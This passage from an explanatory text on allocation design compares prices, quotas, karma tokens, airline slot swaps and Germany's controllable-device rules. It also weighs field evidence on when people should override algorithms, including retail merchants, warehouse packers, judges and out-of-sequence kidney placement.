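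Setting a price requires little knowledge of individuals. The road authority that charged Pigou's toll did not have to find out who was in a hurry, because drivers decided for themselves whether to pay. It did have to predict how they would respond, and some systems tolerate a wrong prediction better than others. Suppose a utility expects a surcharge of 20 cents a kilowatt-hour to reduce demand on the three homes' line from 14 kilowatts to 10. On a very cold evening, the families pay the surcharge and use 12, and the line overloads. A quota would have held them to 10, but it might have denied another kilowatt to a family that would gladly have paid five times the surcharge for it.

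The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the choice between prices and quotas in 1974. Roughly, a price is better when overshooting the target does little harm, and a quota is better when the damage rises steeply beyond some point. Prices therefore suit most efficiency goals, while a hard stability limit calls for direct control of the quantity.

People also object that prices favour the rich, and their opposition may prevent a government from charging the price that theory recommends. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes several such disputes. Critics of tolled express lanes on American highways nicknamed them "Lexus lanes". In New York, William Vickrey worked out congestion pricing for the subway in 1952, but Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, after lawsuits and protests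 on behalf of poorer commuters and small businesses. The peak toll was $9 instead of the $15 first proposed, and even $15 was below the estimated toll needed to eliminate congestion.

### Credits that nobody can buy

An alternative is to ask drivers how urgent their journeys are and give the fast lane to those with the most urgent ones, but drivers could exaggerate, as home A could about its kilowatts. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980, which applies when a group makes a single decision among three or more options without payments. If nobody can gain by lying, and the group's decision rule never picks an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for no one, then the rule must amount to choosing a person at random and doing what that person wants.

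Charging money gets around this result, and Elokda and colleagues argue that repeating the allocation can too. In their "karma" scheme, every driver holds tokens that nobody can buy or sell. Drivers bid tokens each day for a place in the fast lane, and the highest bidders get in, up to the number of cars the lane can carry without slowing down. Each winner gives up the tokens they bid or, in another version, the number in the lowest winning bid. At the end of the day the system divides those tokens among all the drivers, so using the lane today makes it harder to use it tomorrow.

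Suppose a consultant and a nurse compete for one place, and each has 10 tokens. The consultant would pay $20 for the place on any day. The nurse would pay $2 on most days, but $10 on Fridays, when her shift starts early. An auction for money would give the consultant the place every day.

With tokens, the consultant and the nurse each start the week with 10. He bids 2 each day from Monday to Thursday, and she bids nothing. The system shares out his payment equally between them, so he loses 1 token a day and she gains 1. By Friday he has 6 and she has 14. She bids 8, which he can't match, and gets the lane. The system shares out her 8 tokens, and both end the week with 10. The consultant got the lane on the days when the nurse hardly needed it, but he couldn't use money to outbid her on Friday.

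Elokda and colleagues prove that under certain conditions such bidding leads to the same result as applying the product rule used for the three homes to people's long-run gains. The proof concerns an equilibrium, in which every driver bids as well as possible given what the others do, and real drivers may not bid that well.

Like the product rule, karma does not account for some people needing something more than others do. If the nurse started early every day, she would get no extra tokens and could win no more than her usual share. A driver whose disability makes every traffic jam painful would have the same problem and would need a guaranteed place outside the bidding. Karma is useless for things people need only once or twice in their lives, such as donated lungs, because a patient who gives way has no later turn to save tokens for.

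A city would also have to decide what the tokens can buy. Elokda and colleagues suggest that it could run separate accounts for roads and electricity or combine them. A combined account lets a family give up the fast lane to charge its car sooner, but a parent with a long commute may have fewer tokens left for the household's electricity.

### Airlines that choose which flights to delay

Airlines already operate under quotas of this kind. When fog or storms reduce the number of planes that can land at a busy American airport, the Federal Aviation Administration holds incoming flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot, in the order of the original timetable. Each airline may then swap its flights among its own slots, provided each flight can reach its new slot in time.

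In the example below, two airlines each have three flights due at an airport that normally accepts one every ten minutes. Fog reduces this to one every twenty. Flight A3 carries many passengers with long-distance connections, so airline A swaps its slot with A2's.

| Flight | Timetable | Slot assigned | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| B1 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:20 |
| A2 | 9:20 | 9:40 | 10:20 |
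| B2 | 9:30 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| A3 | 9:40 | 10:20 | 9:40 |
| B3 | 9:50 | 10:40 | 10:40 |

Airline A's flights are 60 minutes late in total, with or without the swap, and airline B's slots don't change. The agency only needs to know the timetable and how many planes the airport can take. To make the same improvement itself, it would need to know which passengers are connecting to which flights, when each crew reaches its legal limit of hours and where each aircraft has to be in the evening. Airlines have commercial reasons to keep some of this private.

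How a quota is set affects whether people report honestly. Until the late 1990s, the agency rationed slots by the airlines' latest estimates of when their flights would arrive. An airline that reported a delay or cancellation could lose its slot, so it had a reason not to report, and the slot might then go unused. Rationing by the original timetable removes this penalty. Software also moves other flights up to fill a released slot and gives the airline that released it a later one it can use.

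An airline with only one flight that morning has nothing to swap. The passengers on A2 wait an hour instead of 20 minutes and have no say in it, because the quota leaves the choice to the airline.

### Bargaining between control centres

In an American air traffic program for congested airspace, airlines submit several acceptable routes for each flight, and a central system assigns one, weighing total efficiency against fairness between airlines. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing that central decision with bargaining among regional control centres, each trying to minimize congestion in its own airspace.

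Every centre proposes a plan that gives each flight one of its routes. The centres then take turns naming the plan they prefer and offering the others credits for accepting it. A plan that sends extra traffic over Atlanta becomes more attractive to the Atlanta centre as the credits add up. If the centres start repeating the same cycle of choices, they trade credits in smaller amounts. They stop when they all name the same plan or hardly mind which one they get. No centre has to reveal what a plan costs it or how much it values a credit.

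The centres could still agree on a plan that is poor for the system as a whole, so Im and colleagues add a central authority. If a deal would require a centre to spend more credits than it holds, the authority rejects the deal and starts another round. It also gives that centre's congestion more weight in a shared score that all the centres consider when making new proposals.

The authority controls how long the bargaining lasts with a number, κ, that works somewhat like a tax. It raises no revenue, but the higher it is, the less each credit is worth and the sooner centres run out. Im and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most κ × B, rounded up, where B is the largest difference in cost between two plans for any centre. If B is 6, the bargaining takes at most 3 rounds when κ is 0.5 and at most 12 when κ is 2. Extra rounds take time but tend to produce better plans.

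The method was tested in 10,000 simulations with 30 flights, five possible routes for each, and the control centres for Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta. When credits were worth the most, 98% of the runs ended after one round. When credits were worth the least, the final plan had less total congestion than the first-round plan in 90% of runs, and shared it more equally in 79%. With a high κ, the results were close to those of a central optimiser and better than those from serving flights in order or taking a majority vote. In some runs the bargaining did slightly better than the optimiser, which uses a partly random search and had evidently not found the best plan.

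Every run used the same three centres and the same routes, so it is unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. The proposal also gives airlines and passengers no new choices. Airlines would submit routes as they do now, and control centres, rather than a national centre, would choose among them. Slot swapping is much simpler and leaves more decisions to the airlines.

### Germany's guaranteed minimum

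Germany combines a quota with compulsory control under section 14a of its energy act. *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen nach §14a EnWG* (2024), a guide from the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bamberg, summarises the rules. Since January 2024, local grid operators have had both the right and the duty to reduce power to newly installed heat pumps, home car chargers, cooling systems and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts, especially when grid security is at risk.

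The German Energy Agency, dena (2024), explains that connecting heat pumps and chargers can't wait until companies have expanded the local grid. An operator with the power to limit these devices can connect them straight away and still prevent overloads in the meantime.

According to Ohra Energie, a regional supplier, the law forbids the operator to switch a device off completely. In the basic case, the minimum power that must remain available is 4.2 kilowatts. *§14a (EnWG) Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen*, a data sheet from the manufacturer Charge Amps, gives the same figure as the temporary limit for car chargers. At that limit, a car would receive 12.6 kilowatt-hours over three hours, enough for about 70 kilometres of driving, instead of the 33 kilowatt-hours a typical 11-kilowatt charger would deliver.

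When a household has several such devices, an energy management system can divide one combined allowance among them. With an allowance of 7.5 kilowatts, the household might give 5 to the car before a long drive and 2.5 to the heat pump, or the reverse on a freezing night. The operator needs to know only the total.

In return, customers receive a flat annual reduction in their grid fees by default. Those who meter the device separately can choose a lower fee per kilowatt-hour instead. Since 2025, customers with a smart meter have also been able to combine the flat reduction with fees that vary by time of day, which give households a reason to shift their use before the operator has to intervene.

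However, the list of devices is closed. Owners of other equipment can't volunteer for control in return for lower fees, and night storage heaters aren't on the list (Stadtwerke Bamberg, 2025). A closed list is easier to administer, but it excludes people who might willingly accept a limit and imposes one on people who might not.

The minimum doesn't limit how often the operator can intervene. When the regulator published its first draft in 2022, the government told the Bundestag that reductions would be a last resort, allowed only under a concrete and acute threat to the local grid, which the operator would have to prove to the regulator on request. A critique for the consumer federation vzbv (2022) objected that the draft set no limit on the hours of control per day. As in South Australia, this power reduces the pressure on the operator to invest, in this case in a bigger cable. A regulator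 who wants the limits to stay temporary should publish the hours of control for each district and ask when the new cable is due.

### What happens when the default changes

The best evidence on defaults comes from the Canadian experiment by Bailey and colleagues, which ran from February 2022 to June 2023. It compared households that had to act themselves with households whose utility acted for them.

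The researchers selected 1,661 homeowners from about 9,000 customers who had downloaded the utility's app. These homeowners lived near a large city and had an electric water heater, electric baseboard heating or a fast car charger. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. One group was offered automatic control, in which the utility would turn down thermostats, switch off water heaters and delay car charging unless the household cancelled. A second group was offered the same equipment, but its members had to operate it themselves through the app. A third had to cut back by hand. Two comparison groups had no events.

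Each participating household had its own random schedule of about three events a month, each on a weekday from 7 to 10 am or from 5 to 8 pm. It received notices 21 hours and 2 hours before each event. Because the dates were random, the researchers could compare a household's use during events with its own use at other times and with other households' use.

| | Utility acts by default | Household acts through the app | Household acts by hand |
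|---|---|---|---|
| Share of invited households that joined | 42% | 48% | 59% |
| Change in use during events | −26.3% | −4.8% | −5.3% |
| Change averaged over all invited households | −13.7% | −3.7% | −2.8% |

The first two groups had identical equipment, so technology can't explain the difference between them. Remote control did not help households that still had to remember to use it, and in morning events the app group's reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of the default was also widespread, with statistically clear reductions in 80% of individual households under automatic control, compared with about a fifth in each of the other two groups.

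Automatic control was only slightly less popular than the app, at 42% against 48%. That gap is at the edge of statistical significance, and both figures are lower partly because electricians could not complete some installations. The last row of the table is the most useful for a utility planning a scheme, because it includes people who said no. The average household in the study used 1.8 kilowatts. To cut demand by 1 megawatt, a utility would have to invite about 4,100 such households to automatic control, 15,000 to the app or 20,000 to the manual scheme. A utility with 20,000 suitable customers can therefore get the megawatt with the manual scheme, without controlling any equipment. The households in the study had already chosen to install an energy app, so a utility that invited everybody would probably get less from each.

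Paying households more made no detectable difference. In a normal event, they earned one Canadian dollar for a 10% cut, two for 30% and three for 50%. In a "high" event, they earned one, three and six. Bailey and colleagues take the result as evidence that the effort of responding is a bigger barrier than the size of the reward. They may be right, but the test was weak, because households that could cut only 10 or 20% earned one dollar in either kind of event. The higher rates gave an extra incentive only to households that could reach 30%.

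After controlling for the programme and the household's appliances, households earning more than $150,000 a year cut their use by about 10 percentage points less than those earning under $50,000. More of the reductions in use from small rewards therefore come from poorer households, much as in the Swedish surveys.

The experiment also casts doubt on karma. If people won't press a button to earn a dollar, few will study the traffic each morning and choose a bid. A real scheme would probably need software to bid for drivers, and most of them would keep the default bidding strategy.

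### The peak after the peak

In the two hours after an event, households under automatic control used about 23% more electricity than they otherwise would have, as water tanks and rooms warmed up again and cars resumed charging. At average rates of use, an event saved roughly 1.4 kilowatt-hours, and this rebound offset 0.8 of them. The other two groups showed no such increase.

A rebound doesn't matter much if the utility only needs to get through the three hours, but it can create a new peak. Suppose a district uses 10 megawatts until 8 pm and 9 afterwards. If all its homes behaved like those under automatic control, demand would fall to 7.4 megawatts during the event and then jump to 11.1, which is higher than the peak the utility wanted to avoid. The experiment didn't cause this problem because the households' events fell on different days.

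Bailey and colleagues suggest staggering the events or turning devices down only partly. If half the homes in the example started and finished an hour later, demand between 8 and 9 pm would be about 8.9 megawatts, because the second half would still be using less power while the first half caught up. Direct control has an advantage in staggering because the software can choose when each home's heater comes back on, whereas a price that drops at 8 pm gives everyone a reason to switch on then.

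### Convenience or inattention?

Bailey and colleagues attribute the success of automatic control to the effort it saved. On their account, households were willing to use less for a small reward, but finding the app and turning off a water heater was too much trouble, so they were happy for the utility to do it. Households had joined voluntarily and got two warnings, and they opted out for only 4% of devices.

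However, if having to press a button deters people who want to save electricity, it may also deter people who want a warm room. In that case, the utility gets its reduction partly because people aren't paying attention, and the 4% doesn't show that everyone else approved. Similarly, the app group left most of its devices running, but that doesn't prove its members objected to turning them off.

The app's records give some support to the first explanation. Among households under automatic control, use fell by 24.6% on event days when they opened the app, which had the cancel button, and by 21.8% on event days when they didn't. If many households had objected but failed to cancel because they weren't paying attention, the reduction should have been smaller on the days they opened the app. But people may have opened the app on days when they were already keen to save, so the comparison isn't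 conclusive.

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports trials in California with 1,385 households that had volunteered for a smart thermostat. The trials offered free installation to a randomly chosen group, while another group kept its old thermostats. Engineering estimates predicted savings of 1.3% in electricity and 4.0% in gas. Over 18 months of data, the thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results clearly rule out the predicted gas saving, but the evidence against the much smaller predicted electricity saving is weaker.

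Users' own settings seem to explain the shortfall. The schedules users programmed matched official advice on average, but they overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually to a temperature that used more energy. The engineers had assumed in their models that people would leave an efficient schedule alone. Households that chose efficient settings saved about as much as the engineers predicted, but Brandon and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect, since such households may differ in other ways.

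These people paid enough attention to adjust a thermostat when they felt uncomfortable. The Canadian households could also cancel a heating cut by adjusting the thermostat, and thermostats made up 90% of the devices they opted out. So most people who left their heating alone probably didn't mind the change much. The argument is weaker for water heaters and cars, because people may not notice a cold tank until they shower or an uncharged battery until morning, when it is too late to cancel.

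The utility could test whether households stay in because they agree to automatic control or because they aren't paying attention. Before an event, it could ask a random sample of households whether they want to take part, pay them the same small sum for either answer, and then do as they say. If about 96% say yes, automatic control is doing what people want, but if half say no, it has been relying on their inattention. The utility could also put the cancel button directly in the notification for some households and behind several screens for others. Opt-outs would rise with the easier button if many people objected, and would hardly change if few did.

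It would also help to know which households opt out. Each had about 50 events, so a rate of 4% could mean that every household cancelled twice or that one in 25 cancelled every time. The second pattern would suggest that the scheme doesn't suit a few homes, perhaps because of a baby or an illness, and the utility could exempt them.

### What removing the opt-out gains

Direct control without an opt-out is fast, and in principle the manager can count on the whole reduction. It also requires the most knowledge from the manager, because households cannot correct its errors. When a Colorado utility locked some customers' thermostats on a hot day, for instance, those customers could not turn the cooling back up. The manager also loses a source of information, since opt-outs show where a command is causing trouble.

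The Canadian figures suggest that removing the opt-out would gain little on an ordinary evening. If opted-out devices are typical, the utility loses about 4% of the reduction at an opt-out rate of 4%. It could make that up by recruiting 42 more homes for every 1,000 already enrolled.

However, the average opt-out rate can be much lower than the rate on a very cold night. People are most likely to cancel a heating cut when it is very cold, which is also when the grid may be closest to its limit. If opt-outs rise from 4% to 30% on the coldest evening of the year, the utility could lose the reduction it needs to prevent a blackout. It should check its records for the coldest evenings before deciding. If opt-outs rise that far, it could let people opt out of ordinary events and make cuts compulsory only under the emergency exception to the right to refuse.

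## Deciding when people on the spot may overrule the system

A caretaker who keeps the heating on for a tenant just home from hospital is deciding for someone else, unlike a household that opts out. The argument for letting him do so is that he has information the software lacks. The strength of that argument depends on how often people in his position are right to overrule the software and how much harm they cause when they are wrong.

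### Knowledge that stays local

The best-known version of this argument is Hayek's case against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that an economy depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Nearly everyone has some of this knowledge, and it changes from day to day. A planning board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded that the people who know the circumstances should decide.

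Hayek didn't think local knowledge was enough, because the person on the spot can't see what the rest of the economy needs. Prices supply some of that information. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Someone who overrides an automated manager often gets no such signal. A coordinator who offers a kidney to the 400th patient on a list loses nothing by it and never meets the patients she passed over. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest when the person on the spot also suffers from any harm to others, or at least knows what that harm is.

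Better sensors and AI weaken some of the argument for letting people on the spot overrule the system. The Zurich heating controller had no room temperature readings, but cheap sensors could have provided them. Software no longer has to work from averages, because a model can use each household's own records. It can even learn to imitate skills that people can't put into words, as long as somebody has recorded both the situation and how the person responded.

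Other parts of the argument for local judgment still hold. A sensor can report that a tenant came home from hospital this morning only if someone thought beforehand to collect that information, and the tenant may not want the utility to have it. Rare events leave few examples to learn from. People still have reasons to misreport, as home A did when it exaggerated the value of its kilowatts. People also gather some local knowledge only because they are free to act on it. A shop manager who can't change her orders has little reason to find out whether the street will be closed next week.

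The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby identified a different limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a building's heating faces 12 kinds of disturbance, such as a cold wind or a stuck valve, and the controller has three settings. If different disturbances lead to different results under the same setting, then

number of different results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

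Here the controller can't reduce the number of different results below 12 ÷ 3 = 4. It needs at least 12 responses to bring every case to the same comfortable temperature.

AI can help a controller tell the 12 disturbances apart and choose the best of its three settings, but it can't add a fourth. The Zurich software could block a heat pump but not start one, however good its forecast. A caretaker can free the valve, lend out a portable heater or knock on a door, so letting him act gives the system more responses. A designer can also reduce the disturbances, for example by having the valves serviced every autumn, which would leave the caretaker with less to correct.

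### Why overridden cases are a poor comparison

Hayek and Ashby explain why an override might help, but not how often it does. The obvious test, comparing cases in which people overrode the software with cases in which they accepted its advice, can easily give the wrong answer.

Suppose a merchant follows the software on 900 products with steady sales and overrides it on 100 that are hard to predict. The steady products earn $50 each and the others lose $10 each. If the software's choices would have lost $30 on each of the hard products, every override saved $20, even though comparing the two groups makes her overrides look like mistakes. Similarly, a merchant who overrides the software only on bestsellers will look skilled even if each override reduces profit.

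To measure the effect of an override, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can find out by randomly choosing who may override, or which overrides take effect.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a car parts retailer where merchants could change a software tool's stock decisions. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by about 5.8%, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing, which have a short sales history for the software to learn from. These results come from a single retailer, and software may be unusually well suited to car parts, many of which sell steadily for years.

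*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers improved on the retailer's forecasts when historical data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but did harm when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, also expect the best arrangement to depend on uncertainty and on how far ahead the forecast extends. Their retail field experiment covered about 1,888 products and distinguished full automation, automation that people could adjust, and forecasts that people made with the software's help.

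At the online fashion shop Zalando, software sets most prices and managers can override it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two experiments there that varied whether the managers' changes took effect. Some kinds of override improved the company's results and others made them worse. A model could predict some of the harmful ones. One of the experiments, with 32,000 products, included only overrides that the researchers expected to do badly, so its results don't apply to the managers' overrides in general.

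### Packers, hiring managers and judges

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses receive instructions from software about which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages and that these packages took longer to pack. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons. Sometimes the packer has information that the software lacks, for instance that a coat will fold smaller than its size in the database. At other times the instructions are too fiddly to follow, and the packer uses a bigger box.

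The researchers then wrote a new algorithm that predicted when packers would switch to a bigger box and adjusted its instructions in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Sun and colleagues report that, for the packages the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching fell from about 30% to about 24% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. This shows that the new instructions were better, but the packers may still have been right to depart from the old ones, since an awkward package takes longer whatever the packer does. Their departures were also useful because they showed which instructions people found hard to carry out.

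*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the firms introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, and people hired with its help stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made the most exceptions ended up with worse staff on average. They should have ended up with better staff if they had made the exceptions because they noticed something good about an applicant.

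Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with each other instead of comparing overridden hires with accepted ones. But the managers weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may also have been worse at keeping staff. How long people stay is also only one measure of a good hire.

Overrides are hard to evaluate in bail decisions because, if a judge jails a defendant against the software's advice, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the overrides were no better than random. Based on the average, a court might abolish discretion, but if it could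 identify the judges who did better than the algorithm, it would want to let them keep overruling it. Identifying them would require many cases per judge, since a few good results could be luck.

### Kidneys offered out of sequence

In most of these examples a bad override reduces a company's profits, but when staff in the United States bypass the ranked list for donated organs, a bad override harms particular patients.

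After a donor dies, the national computer system ranks the patients who could receive each kidney, mainly by how long they have waited. A regional procurement organisation then makes offers in that order, and each patient's hospital accepts or refuses. Meanwhile, the kidney deteriorates on ice. After many refusals, the organisation's staff may skip ahead to a hospital they expect to accept, which can give the kidney to any of its patients. This practice, called allocation out of sequence, may save a kidney that would otherwise go to waste, but the hospitals they skipped may never learn that a kidney was available for their patients.

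The practice used to be rare, with about one transplanted organ in 45 going out of sequence in 2018. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that the rate for kidneys rose from 2.3% in 2020 to 15.8% in 2023. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, put the 2024 figure at 22.6%, or 4,595 kidneys. Across all organs, the rate was 19% in 2024 and 15.2% in June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

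Two changes at about the same time probably contributed to staff bypassing the list more often. In March 2021 the network began offering kidneys first within 250 nautical miles of the donor, so staff had to contact more hospitals and, for some kidneys, search for longer. Federal regulators also began to judge procurement organisations partly by how many of their organs hospitals transplanted. The first change gives staff a good reason to bypass the list more often, but the second also encourages them to do so when a few more phone calls would have found a patient by following the list.

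Supporters of bypassing the waiting list say that the kidneys involved are poor and hard to place. To test this, Yu and colleagues looked at pairs of kidneys from the same donor in which one was given to a patient in list order and the other wasn't. The number of kidneys given out of order in such pairs rose from 97 in 2020 to 1,698 in 2024. Staff also began bypassing patients much earlier in the list for these pairs, at a median position of 393 in 2020 and 28 in 2024.

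| Median or share, 2020–2024 | Kidney placed in order | Kidney from the same donor, placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the recipient on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Time on ice | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Recipient's years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients who had not yet needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |

If staff worried that hardly any hospital would take the donor's kidneys, they could have called the hospital that had just accepted the first one. In 2024 only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to that hospital. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between the two groups of recipients, so the extra freedom to choose a recipient did not measurably improve survival.

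Comparing the paired kidneys is clever but imperfect. The national data don't record whether one kidney had a damaged artery, which the staff would have known. Right kidneys, which usually have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant, made up 57.7% of those placed out of order and 42.3% of the others. A hospital that has accepted one risky kidney may also not want to double its risk by accepting the donor's other one. And because the study includes only transplanted kidneys, it can't show how many would have gone to waste if staff had kept to the list. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation*, a report from a single hospital, also notes that kidneys are placed out of sequence for many different reasons.

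### The federal response

On 21 February 2025 the federal health department directed the transplant network, OPTN, to fix its allocation rules and bring its members into line with them. OPTN (2025) responded with a plan in March. In August the department launched a public dashboard that shows possible out-of-sequence allocation by organisation and period (Health Resources and Services Administration, *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*). The Administration, or HRSA, is the agency within the department that oversees the network. Its *A Year in Review* (2026) adds that HRSA developed internal compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations and had the network pause related work on continuous distribution, the kind of scoring already used for lungs.

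Federal rules allow a departure from the list to avoid wasting an organ. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes the department's view that this clause gives authority to transplant hospitals, not procurement organisations, and covers only organs that would otherwise go to waste. This makes some sense, because a hospital knows its own patients. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* examines the idea that hospitals skip patients whom they judge better off waiting for another kidney. But a hospital can judge this only for its own patients, while the procurement organisation keeps track of the time and receives all the refusals.

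The most promising part of the response is an attempt to turn a common override into a rule. A working group drafted an expedited pathway for "hard to place" kidneys, so that staff would follow a faster procedure instead of breaking the normal one. In the version that OPTN (2025) recorded in May, one way for a kidney to qualify was to have spent six hours on ice. The criteria did not include whether the donor had been on continuous dialysis because the network did not yet collect that information, although staff at the donor's hospital would have it.

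By August, the network's data advisers had objected to the six-hour test, according to the minutes of its kidney committee (OPTN, 2025). They said the current system can't establish how long a kidney had been on ice when staff first offered it out of sequence, so nobody could audit the rule. This especially worried them because six hours on ice would qualify any kidney, however good. A procurement organisation could use the faster procedure just by waiting.

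In April 2026 the network's board heard that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen since 2025. OPTN (2026) also records a new definition of an organ offer and says members will have to document offers electronically. Until then the network had consistently tracked offers only for organs that were later transplanted. If staff bypassed 200 patients and the kidney still went unused, the attempt could be missing from the figures, which makes bypassing look more successful than it is. Several other parts of the work were still in development or paused.

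### Do bypasses prevent waste?

OPTN says that the share of unused organs has risen as bypassing has increased, which is evidence against the claim that bypassing solved the problem. But procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys of lower expected quality, which would increase both waste and bypassing. Even more kidneys might have gone unused without the bypasses.

The following year's figures can also be read in more than one way. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the 12 months before November 2024 with the 12 months after. The share of kidney transplants made out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, and the share of adult donors' kidneys that hospitals used rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. These changes seem at first to show that staff bypassed patients less often and wasted a smaller share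 of kidneys.

The counts are less encouraging than the percentages. Hospitals left about 1,040 fewer kidneys unused, but procurement organisations recovered about 1,190 fewer, and the number of transplants fell by 155. Staff may have stopped recovering kidneys nobody would have taken, in which case little was lost. They may also have become more cautious about recovering kidneys they could previously have placed by skipping ahead. He and colleagues warn that the network changed its formula for scoring kidneys at the start of the second period and the federal government acted against bypassing during it, so the data can't separate the causes.

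The breakdown by kidney quality is more useful. Hospitals were already using 97% of the kidneys with the best scores, so there was little waste to prevent, and the bypass rate for these fell from 8.0% to 5.6%. Among the kidneys with the worst scores, most of which went unused, the rate stayed at about 30%. If the pressure on staff mainly removed the bypasses that were least likely to prevent waste, it had the effect a regulator would want. The network could get firmer evidence by starting the expedited pathway after 50 refusals in some randomly chosen weeks and after 150 in others, then counting every kidney, including the unused ones.

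### A rule for permitting an override

The evidence suggests that an override is worth permitting when the local person is likely to be right and a mistake would do little harm. A designer can write this as

p × G > (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance that the local person is right, G is the gain if they are, and H is the harm to others if they aren't. Rearranging it gives the lowest chance of being right at which the override is worth permitting, H / (G + H). The figures in the table are invented.

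| Override | Gain if right | Harm to others if wrong | Chance of being right must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker keeps the heating on for a sick tenant | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Packer takes a bigger box | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Grid dispatcher refuses an order to disconnect a district | 20 | 980 | 98% |

The caretaker should be free to act on a suspicion, while the dispatcher should normally obey even if she is fairly sure the order is a mistake.

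A decision to skip ahead on the list proves right if the kidney would otherwise have gone unused. Suppose that saving a kidney is worth 10 points and that needlessly passing over a patient with a higher claim does 4 points of harm (these values are also invented). Staff should then skip ahead only if the chance of waste is above 4/14, or 29%. If 10% of kidneys still unplaced after 30 refusals end up unused, the expected gain from skipping ahead is 1 point and the expected harm is 3.6. If 50% of those still unplaced after 400 refusals end up unused, the gain is 5 and the harm is 2. On these figures, skipping ahead at position 393 was reasonable and skipping ahead at position 28 was not, unless staff knew something particular about the kidney.

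The value of p, the chance that the override is right, should come from a record of past overrides rather than from the person's confidence. Someone who feels 80% sure may be right half the time, and staff have a reason to feel sure if regulators judge their organisation by its number of transplants. G, the gain, should be smaller if the override may not work, since the second hospital can also refuse. H, the harm, should include the harm from repeated overrides. If hospitals learn that staff will skip down the list after a few refusals, those that want kidneys may put more effort into becoming the hospital that staff call.

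The rule also adds up gains and losses across people, so a large enough benefit to one patient always outweighs another's place in the queue. Someone who thinks patients have a right to be offered organs in order would use the rule to help decide which exceptions the law should create, but would not let staff use it to make their own.

### Designing the power to override

The simplest design lets people override the system whenever they like. This suits low-stakes decisions that are easy to reverse and show results quickly, such as choosing a box. It is a poor fit for allocating organs, because the patients who lose out when someone overrides the system may never find out.

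Asking staff for a reason when they overrule the system makes them pause and gives reviewers something to check, but it works only if the reasons are informative. The transplant network's codes for skipping a patient include one for "other". To count the bypasses between 2020 and 2024, Yu and colleagues had to search the notes attached to that code for words such as "aggressive" and "open offer", and found more than a million skipped offers that way. According to *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation*, such coding makes the practice look rarer than it is. The network now plans to require a documented justification whenever staff choose "other". A reason is better if somebody else can verify it, for example from a photograph of a damaged artery.

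A manager could instead give each worker a fixed number of overrides, say ten a month. Workers then have to save them for the cases that matter most, and nobody has to judge their reasons. But the software's errors aren't spread evenly over the month. If a supplier's strike makes every stock forecast wrong, the merchant uses up her ten by the second day, just when her knowledge is most valuable. Workers under such a limit need a way to ask for more overrides.

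Another option is to allow only small adjustments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict students' scores in a standardised test, using either a statistical model or their own judgement. About a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, a limit of 2 points was almost as attractive as one of 10. A little control can therefore persuade people to use software that predicts better than they do, and the limit reduces the damage a bad adjustment can do.

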